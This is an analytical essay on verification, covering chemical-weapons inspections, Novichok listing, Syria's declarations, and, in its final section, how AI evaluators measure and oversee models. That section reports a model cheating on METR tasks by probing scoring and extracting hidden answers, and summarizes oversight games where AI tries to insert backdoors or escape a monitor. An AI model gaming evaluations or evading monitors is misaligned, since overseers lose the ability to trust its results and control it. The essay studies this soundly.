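No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by November 2024, according to *Strengthening the CWC Verification Regime* (Costanzi, 2024), an American chemist's statement to the members' annual conference. By 2006 the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violating the Convention, but had not requested an inspection of any of them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) recounts that after American-led missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018, the disarmament specialist Paul Walker asked why a government that knew enough to choose targets had not sent inspectors instead.

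Tucker gives several reasons for this reluctance. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify the request. Inspectors may find nothing, especially if nobody knows exactly where to look. The accused state can retaliate by demanding to inspect a sensitive site in the accuser's country. The OPCW's Executive Council might also vote to block the request. The longer members go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will seem. IAEA officials came to avoid special inspections in much the same way.

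Costanzi wants members to make challenge inspections routine. He argues that a well-founded suspicion should be enough to justify one, and that members should be willing to undergo them too. Tucker more modestly proposes starting with small questions, such as whether a particular plant should have been declared, so that members could get used to the procedure before using it for a serious accusation. Either change would help, but some government would have to go first and face most of the diplomatic backlash.

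### Matching a sample to a library

Inspectors who take a sample at a plant usually analyse it there with a portable gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube. Different chemicals travel through the tube at different speeds, so they come out one after another. The mass spectrometer breaks each chemical's molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts these by mass. The result is a spectrum, a chart showing how many fragments have each mass.

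Software compares this spectrum with a library of spectra from known chemicals and reports a match if two are similar enough. Police use fingerprints in the same way, and can name the person who left a print only if they already have that person's prints on file. A nuclear laboratory, by contrast, can measure the enrichment of a uranium particle without having seen a similar one before.

Rules that the member states adopted in 1997 also let OPCW inspectors use on-site analysis at chemical plants only to check for undeclared listed chemicals, unless the plant's representative agrees to more. The inspectors therefore run the software in a "blinded" mode, which hides the raw data from the operator and shows only matches with listed chemicals and their stable breakdown products. The software's library held about 2,000 of these chemicals in 2006.

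Suppose a sample contains an ordinary solvent, a listed precursor and an unlisted nerve agent. What the inspector learns depends on both the library and the software setting:

| In the sample | All data visible, large library | All data visible, listed chemicals only | Blinded mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | Identified | Unidentified signal | Nothing |
| Listed precursor | Identified | Identified | Identified |
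| Unlisted nerve agent | Identified, if the library includes it | Unidentified signal | Nothing |

An inspector with a small library but all the data would see two unexplained signals and could ask about them, but in blinded mode the inspector would not see them. Because a blinded test cannot detect unlisted agents, a negative result is no evidence that a plant is free of them. Tucker points out that this gives a state that wants to cheat a strong reason to choose an unlisted agent.

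### Trade secrets

Member states wanted this limit because a full analysis can reveal a company's secrets. Garrity Baker of the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, warned that spectra would show what a product contained and how the company had made it, and that competitors might obtain this information. Tucker considers the fear exaggerated, since the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential information without a significant leak. That record is only partly reassuring, because inspectors had rarely taken samples at commercial plants. As a safeguard, Tucker also suggests letting inspectors see all the data, then making them erase it and leave every sample behind.

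Blinded software can also hurt an innocent company. If the company's unlisted product has a spectrum close to that of a listed chemical, a small library may produce a false match, while a larger one could identify the product correctly.

Sampling met other obstacles. The treaty says inspectors "shall" sample at Schedule 2 plants, but several states claimed that sampling was voluntary. The portable equipment weighed 1,500 kg with its accessories and was expensive to transport. Outside laboratories can combine several methods, without blinded software, to work out the structure of a chemical that isn't in any library. But the United States refuses to let samples leave its territory, and India gave itself the right to do the same. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to increase sampling at Schedule 2 plants.

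In 2003 the Scientific Advisory Board recommended adding some unlisted chemicals to the library. The OPCW has since done so, but the Executive Council must approve the additions, and any member can object. The Council approved another batch on 8 July 2025, in the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025), and repeated that inspectors may use such data during inspections only if the inspected state agrees.

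The inspectors' main problem here is therefore a lack of authority. Their instrument can detect unlisted chemicals, and they have a growing library to identify them, but the inspected state decides whether they may use the library in full. A refusal does not prove much, since an honest company may also want to keep its secrets. According to Tucker, inspectors in a challenge inspection over a suspected new agent could insist on seeing all the data and report any refusal to the Council.

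### The Soviet programme and Western silence

Soviet military chemists developed the Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s in a secret programme called Foliant. Former Soviet weapons scientists say the work began at a research centre in Shikhany. Russia has always denied developing the agents.

Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the programme, revealed its existence in 1991. The Russian authorities arrested him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the charges for lack of evidence. He published what he said were the agents' structures only in a memoir nearly two decades later. His first disclosure came before negotiators finished the Convention, so ignorance alone does not explain the agents' absence from the schedules.

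*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s. They did not ask to add them to the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to publicise a new class of nerve agent. Tucker, writing about the Convention's first ten years, also found that several Western countries worried a public list would reveal the molecules' structure to other governments and to terrorists. Russia's denials were another obstacle because they made it harder to establish that anyone had developed the agents as weapons.

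The fear that listing the agents would spread knowledge of them was reasonable. The schedules are public, and an entry confirms that governments take a chemical seriously as a weapon. Even after Mirzayanov's memoir, that confirmation would have helped a would-be poisoner, because published accounts of the agents contradicted one another and no outsider could tell which was right.

But silence also kept the knowledge from inspectors. Tucker mentions a possible compromise in which the OPCW would treat the spectra of especially dangerous unlisted chemicals as confidential. Governments would have had to trust an organisation with staff from many countries, including Russia, and inspectors would still have needed the inspected state's permission to use the data. Even so, inspectors would have been better prepared if a sample or a victim ever turned up.

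In 2011, the Scientific Advisory Board considered the rumours about Novichok agents while preparing for a 2013 treaty review. Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the board had no information that could confirm them scientifically, and that little had changed by 2018. In 2016, scientists at one of the OPCW's designated laboratories had published the spectrum of a chemical they called a Novichok, but nobody could verify that it was one.

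The evidence available to the board justified its caution. Its members knew enough chemistry to assess the agents, but Russia denied that the programme had existed and other governments kept their intelligence secret. Anyone reassured by the lack of confirmation would have been mistaken.

### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, in southern England. Britain blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess fell ill after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent. She died on 8 July.

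Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and several designated laboratories independently found the chemical that Britain had reported. The OPCW's public summary called it a toxic chemical and did not use the name Novichok.

The laboratories could therefore identify an agent that was not on the schedules. But they had unusually good conditions, including victims, a known location, a government that wanted the analysis done and an earlier British result to check. They could also use any method. Inspectors on a routine visit to a plant secretly making the agent would have had none of these advantages, and their software might have been set to ignore the agent.

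The OPCW's Director-General then asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study new nerve agents, and asked member states to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, though other governments may have replied privately. Russia sent published papers and patents that it had already cited to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents. Kelle finds that these documents did not support the claim. The board recommended that member states consider adding new agents to the schedules, and urged governments to share information in ways that would limit the risk of spreading it.

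### The 2019 amendments

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. On 30 November, Russia proposed its own five groups of chemicals. The first two covered a small part of the families in the Western proposal, and the other three were new.

The Executive Council approved the Western proposal on 14 January 2019, with Russia standing aside. On 25 February it rejected the Russian proposal, mainly because the OPCW's staff had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all members. In September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes, which were the first amendments to the schedules,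 took effect on 7 June 2020, about 29 years after Mirzayanov's first disclosure.

Costanzi and Koblentz welcome the changes but find gaps. The new entries cover the two large families of Novichoks, including the one to which the Salisbury agent reportedly belonged, and one other, chemically different Novichok. They also cover two families of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The lists still omit close relatives of the single Novichok, another family that Mirzayanov described, and many other carbamates.

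The amendments also did little to reveal past work on the agents, because states did not have to declare former research sites they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany. It said it was doing so because it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. But if it completed the demolition before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new entries.

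Kelle adds that some of the newly listed chemicals already fell within a broad category in Schedule 2, though the family linked to Salisbury did not.

Kelle estimates that the definitions of the two Western families cover at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Russia made the fair technical objection that many of them might not be very toxic. But the Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial use for any of the chemical families it reviewed, so a broad definition was unlikely to inconvenience industry much.

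Even with a broad definition, laboratories have to record reference spectra for particular chemicals, and they can do so for only a tiny fraction of 300 billion. An agent can therefore be on the schedules but have no match in the inspectors' library. *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, counts 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals in the OPCW's 2024 handbook.

In August 2020, less than three months after the amendments took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but was not covered by either.

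### Did the broad ban make the lists unnecessary?

Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the Convention already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons before its schedules listed them. Britain relied on the same principle in March 2018, when it accused Russia of involvement in the Salisbury attack and of failing for years to declare a weapons programme dating from the 1970s, although the agents were not on any schedule at the time.

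Novichoks were as illegal as sarin even while they were missing from the schedules, but the ban did not help inspectors find them. Costanzi notes that OPCW inspectors focus mainly on listed chemicals, and that laboratories must pass tests based on those chemicals to work for the organisation. The schedules also determine which plants states declare and what the blinded software can report. Until 2020, a state could therefore make most Novichoks with less risk of detection than if it made sarin.

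Listing the agents earlier would probably have had a limited effect. A state hiding a laboratory would have been unlikely to declare it because the schedules had changed, and inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there. Listing would have helped most if inspectors were already at the right place with a sample, because they could then have tested for the agents without asking permission.

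Kelle argues that no list will ever be complete and suggests that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion. Costanzi thinks frequent updates to the lists are impractical while members are so divided. He would rather have inspectors and laboratories pay more attention to unlisted chemicals. This would let them adapt faster, though states would still control which data inspectors could use on site.

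Members have sometimes applied the broad ban without changing the schedules. In October 2002 Russian special forces pumped an opiate-based gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. The Convention permits some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and lawyers disagreed about whether it allowed this one. In 2021 the conference of member states decided that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision did not add the chemicals to the schedules or require any plant to declare them.

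The Navalny case tested whether members would use the treaty's stronger powers in response to a poisoning with an unlisted agent. Russia first proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the Convention's clarification procedure to put questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The next month 55 states repeated the request, but none demanded a challenge inspection. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who poisoned Navalny, and expects it would have divided the members further.

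## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration, 2013–2026

Inspectors in Syria had no trouble recognising sarin, because it has been on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists from the start. But for more than a decade they could not establish whether Syria had kept any chemical weapons beyond the large stock it declared in 2013 and gave up in full.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Counts of the dead range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to dismantle Syria's chemical arsenal, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

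An international operation removed the declared chemicals from Syria in 2014, and other members of the Convention destroyed them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), part of a monthly series begun in 2013, reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

By that measure Syria had disarmed completely, but Syria itself had written the list of what to destroy. Inspectors watching the destruction could confirm that the declaration was accurate, but not that it included everything.

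### The Declaration Assessment Team

In 2014 the OPCW gave this problem to a group of specialists called the Declaration Assessment Team. The team met repeatedly with Syrian officials, interviewed people from the weapons programme, asked for documents and took samples. When something did not fit the declaration, the team recorded an "outstanding issue" and asked the government to explain it. Syria often responded by amending its declaration, much as Iraq had admitted what UNSCOM could already prove.

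By January 2022 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that month that 20 of the 24 issues raised so far remained open, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). These included undeclared research and production. In May 2026 the OPCW counted 26 issues, 7 resolved and 19 open. It had closed three and opened two in four years, so the number of open issues had fallen by only one. The count is a poor guide to the scale of the problem, since one issue might concern a missing document and another many tonnes of nerve agent.

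Syria's list of warfare agents shows how an issue could stay open. The government first declared four agents and added a fifth after talks with the OPCW, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics. Almost three years into the process, the OPCW reported that laboratory tests of the inspectors' samples had revealed four agents whose presence the government had "not yet adequately explained".

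Like the uranium particles in Iran, these traces did not show how much material there had been. A few grams in a research laboratory, a contaminated tank from another site and a production line can all leave similar residues. To tell them apart, inspectors usually need to see the programme's records or interview the people who ran it. In Syria the government controlled access to both, so the team had to take each laboratory result back to the officials whose first answer had been incomplete. As the amendments accumulated, it became harder to believe that the omissions were oversights or the result of poor record-keeping, though Al-Bab allows that some may have been.

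Another dispute concerned al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility. Syria said it had never made weapons there, but the team concluded from evidence gathered since 2014 that Syria had produced nerve agents at the site or put them into weapons. The team asked for the types and quantities, which Syria did not provide. According to Al-Bab (2021), this was one of the 20 issues still open that year.

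### Evidence from the attacks

Chemical attacks continued after Syria handed over its declared stock. They gave inspectors evidence that visits to declared sites could not, because a sarin attack shows that the attacker had sarin, even if nobody knows where it was kept.

Before the OPCW could use an attack as evidence against Syria's declaration, however, somebody had to establish who was responsible. Several armed groups were fighting in Syria, and sarin used by one of them would not have shown that the government was hiding anything. The OPCW's original teams could not settle this, so the organisation and its members added others:

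| Team | Question it had to answer |
|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Is Syria's declaration accurate and complete? |
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Did somebody use toxic chemicals as weapons? |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, run with the UN, 2015–2017 | Who was responsible for attacks that the mission had confirmed? |
| Investigation and Identification Team, created after a decision of June 2018 | Who was responsible in the cases the joint body had not reported on, and where did the weapons come from? |

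The joint body ended when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. The OPCW's members then voted to have the organisation identify attackers itself.

In 2020 the new team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab (2025) points out that this meant the government had either kept undeclared sarin or started making it again. The attacks alone could not show which. If Syria had resumed production, its 2013 declaration might have been complete at the time, but the government would still have been breaking the Convention and hiding a new programme.

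The team also blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Ltamenah. This was weaker evidence of a hidden stock because chlorine, unlike sarin, has ordinary civilian uses.

On 9 July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, to declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed this penalty.

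Syria cooperated less after the suspension, which was meant to have the opposite effect. It refused a visa to one of the Declaration Assessment Team's experts, and the next round of talks stalled. In November 2022 Nakamitsu told the Security Council that efforts to clarify the declaration had been unsuccessful, according to Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022). OPCW members could have demanded a challenge inspection, but none did. The OPCW kept reporting each month that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

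### Access after December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria's obligations under the Convention and the inspectors' legal rights stayed the same, but the new government wanted to help. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, went to Damascus in February 2025 and called the visit a "reset" after "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites in March. The authorities gave them visas, escorts, and access to staff and buildings.

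This makes Syria an unusually clear test of what had held the inspectors back. Inspectors in Iraq in 1991 gained legal rights, intelligence, pictures and expert colleagues at almost the same time. Those in Syria already had the expertise, the laboratories and most of the rights, and the main change was that the government stopped resisting. They had therefore failed to resolve the issues earlier mostly because they could not use their authority and the government withheld information.

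Cooperation did not bring quick results, partly because there were so many sites to inspect. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. Syria's delegate told the Security Council that inspectors had visited 23 sites in eight deployments by January 2026, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Even if all 23 had been among the additional sites, inspectors would have needed nearly three more years at that pace to visit the rest. Some sites were mined or in dangerous areas, and worsening security forced the inspectors out of Syria from mid-March until the spring of 2026.

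The first evidence from the early visits came from laboratory tests. In August 2025, inspectors took samples from decayed barrels that had been buried. The samples contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Inspectors returned in January 2026 for four more samples, and the designated laboratories found a second agent. The OPCW's May report names neither agent and gives no quantity.

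Evidence could also disappear. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a location near Aleppo, but they had vanished, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The report does not identify their contents. A government can cooperate with inspectors without fully controlling the sites it opens to them.

In January the authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March another three, containing more than 7,500 pages. By October Syria said it had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors also interviewed former weapons experts several times. Under Assad, such interviews had needed the permission of a government that was hiding weapons. Now the witnesses had different reasons for caution, because the authorities were arresting people connected with the programme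 and by late May had detained 18, including senior officers and former scientists.

### The munitions found in May 2026

At the start of May, an OPCW team visited several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It recorded dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria counted 54 bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak and Demir, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). The bombs resembled those used at Ltamenah in 2017, and the other munitions resembled those used at Ghouta. Syria also reported materials for making sarin.

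The sites were in areas that Assad's government had held firmly during the war, according to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. Their location matters because the government had always denied using chemical weapons. Dozens of munitions stored in its strongholds are much harder to attribute to rebels than the few that a rebel group might conceivably have made or captured. Arias said the finds confirmed the OPCW's earlier assessment that Syria's former leaders had withheld information.

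Russia, Assad's main ally, was not persuaded. At the Security Council in June, its delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*. In September, its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the review of Syria's declaration for more than a decade to find "so-called concealed elements" and blame the former government. He said he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings and wanted clear, verifiable evidence, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

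The complaint about delay is weak. Assad's own government amended Syria's declaration 17 times, so the OPCW is unlikely to have invented the gaps. The request for evidence deserves more attention. Syria's new rulers fought Assad and benefit from proof of his crimes. They say that Syrian teams found the munitions and OPCW inspectors then verified them, while the OPCW describes the find in its report as the work of its own deployment, with Syrian support. Outsiders cannot be sure from these accounts who opened each store first. But forging the whole collection would have meant producing dozens of specialised bombs and rockets, and matching documents, without the inspectors noticing. The OPCW also sends its samples to outside laboratories, so it does not rely on Syria's word for what they contain.

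Another objection is that the OPCW should not name attackers at all. Russia opposed the 2018 decision and argued that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could assign responsibility. When several delegations raised the OPCW's role again in November 2025, Arias explained in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) how the members had come to adopt the decision. His explanation shows that the staff were acting on the members' instructions, but it will not satisfy a government that thinks the members had no right to give them.

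### Confirmed and unconfirmed suspicions

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the new finds. This confirmed the team's central suspicion that Assad's government had left weapons, ingredients and at least one factory off its list.

The OPCW had stated that suspicion cautiously, in roughly the words inspectors had used about Iraq. The caution was justified in both cases, although most of Iraq's missing weapons turned out not to exist and some of Syria's did.

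Syria's new government also had an incentive that Iraq's leaders had lacked. It could disclose hidden weapons without confessing to its own crimes, and other states rewarded it for doing so. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of the measures the Executive Council had demanded in 2020. But the members had already agreed that the Council could consider partial progress, and on 9 July the Council restored Syria's voting rights. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) describes this as a reward for Syria's engagement and its willingness to destroy the hidden stocks.

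In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. If Syria's count in May covered the same group of bombs, another 12 remained. The destroyed bombs were in the Convention's Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment, so destroying them removed a means of delivering nerve agent but no nerve agent. Syria's ambassador to the UN complained that Israeli air strikes had at times stopped the work completely.

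The largest question is still how much agent Assad's government made or kept. The OPCW warned in May that the 19 open issues involved large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Inspectors cannot tell from empty bombs how much agent there was, or whether the sarin dropped on Ltamenah was made before 2013 or later. Munitions like the ones used at Ghouta suggest that some of the hidden stock was old, but weapons of the same design could have been made later.

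The number of undeclared sites is uncertain too. By May the OPCW thought at least four of the places it had visited might have to be declared, up from two in January, and it was planning more work to find out what had happened there. It had also begun to reassess the entire programme, with a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, instead of working only through the old list of issues. This is sensible because the Declaration Assessment Team could raise an issue only where it had found a discrepancy, and a site nobody had mentioned might never have produced one.

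Sabrina Dallafior succeeded Arias in 2026. On 24 November she told the members that inspectors had identified more equipment earlier that month, probably for producing or using chemical weapons, according to SANA, Syria's state news agency. Syria was by then asking for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and end its special treatment. Its foreign minister had acknowledged in October that the former government had hidden or destroyed some records, so even a willing state may be unable to supply a complete declaration.

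## How far AI evaluators trail the systems they test, 2023–2026

As of December 2026, no AI inspector appears to be working under an agreement between states. The closest existing work is done by outsiders whom AI companies allow to examine their systems, and by researchers studying how one AI system might check another. Most of the systems involved are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

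AI evaluation involves human evaluators, fixed tests, and AI systems that judge or audit other AI systems, and evidence about one is not direct evidence about the others. Human evaluators can interview a company's staff and ask for its records. A fixed test gives every model the same tasks and produces a score. Neither directly shows whether an AI inspector could effectively check a system more capable than itself. Testing that requires experiments in which AI systems do the checking, and those run so far have been small and artificial.

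### Measuring models by the length of a task

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people skilled in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times to get a length for each task. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In simplified form, for a task of length t and a model with horizon h:

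chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 2 hours and k is 1, it should succeed at a third of 4-hour tasks and two thirds of 1-hour tasks, and reach 80 per cent only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. In practice, success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

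The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a "2-hour task" is one that a newly hired expert could do in 2 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer has to be able to score the answer.

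METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR 2026). A forum post about the new figures, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024.

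The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR updated its tasks again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Why the measurements ran out of range

According to a progress report by METR (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. Even in the enlarged set, only 5 of 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. For a very capable model, nearly all the tasks are shorter, so one extra success or failure on a long task can change the estimate a great deal.

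METR reached this limit in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem, because it cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or breaks a task's rules. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed how METR would score the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had detected a lower rate of cheating in every other public model it had tested the same way. In its evaluation, METR (2026) gives three results, depending on how it treats these attempts:

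| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three rules for scoring attempts that involve cheating is clearly right. Counting such an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

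METR considered none of the figures robust, but still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied partly on the tested company's own figures, as arms inspectors have often had to rely on states' declarations.

METR's November update came about six and a half months after the warning on its chart. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a test that could measure tasks of up to 16 hours in May would have had to reach about 55 hours by then to keep up. The update added much longer tasks, and The Information reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Such tasks are expensive to calibrate, because one person's attempt takes a week. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)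 begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Judgement and everyday work

Kinniment and colleagues also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An AI inspector would need both skills, because it would have to decide what to test and how much weight to give an explanation. These results come from only one round, and METR's staff may be hard to please, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that programs well would make a good evaluator.

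Models also do worse at everyday research than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents, models that work through a task on their own, succeeded at 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded at 35 per cent. If METR's chart applied to this work, agents with a horizon of about a week would succeed at most of these tasks.

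Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart and forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR had already warned that its tasks were cleaner than real jobs, so Naam's figures do not contradict METR's. But Naam is right that a one-week horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for a week.

OpenAI's success rates also varied by type of work, from 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Monitoring is the closest of these to an inspector's job, but the agents were working for the company whose computers they watched, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

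### A weaker system overseeing a stronger one

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. It set AI systems against each other in four games, in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it.

In Mafia, a party game, one player is secretly a killer, and five villagers must identify the killer and vote them out. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third, the Guard, picks the winner from the transcript. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard has to notice it. The program must still pass its ordinary tests but fail on an input the Houdini chooses. The game follows a design Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a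 fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and another model narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating and the Houdini's:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

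The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when it and the Houdini have equal ratings, and a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 per cent, when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher.

Each model also has a general rating, from a website called Chatbot Arena where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The researchers wanted to know how well skill in each game followed this general rating. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which favours oversight. In Backdoor Code, more capable models gained more as saboteurs than as Guards. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's:

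| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | 9.4 per cent |

The result for Debate is the least impressive of the four, although it looks the best. A judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so their chances of holding are multiplied together. Suppose a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, enough to beat a Houdini of equal general ability 91 per cent of the time. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the advantage and the gap cancel out and the Guard wins half the time. With an intermediate system 200 points above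 the first Guard, each link has a 76 per cent chance of holding, and both hold 58 per cent of the time. A third link would reduce this to 56 per cent.

The design of the game matters as much as the number of overseers. Without the built-in advantage, a chain of overseers does worse than a single step. The single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two smaller steps succeed 24 per cent of the time each, so both succeed less than 6 per cent of the time.

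These percentages are estimates from lines that the researchers fitted to the games, not counts of wins. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest saboteurs succeeded barely more than 50 per cent of the time against the weakest Guards. An estimate of 10 per cent for the Guard is hard to reconcile with that result unless the fitted lines extend well beyond the models in the experiment. More capable saboteurs were better at producing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. This is encouraging for weaker overseers, though the researchers say many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

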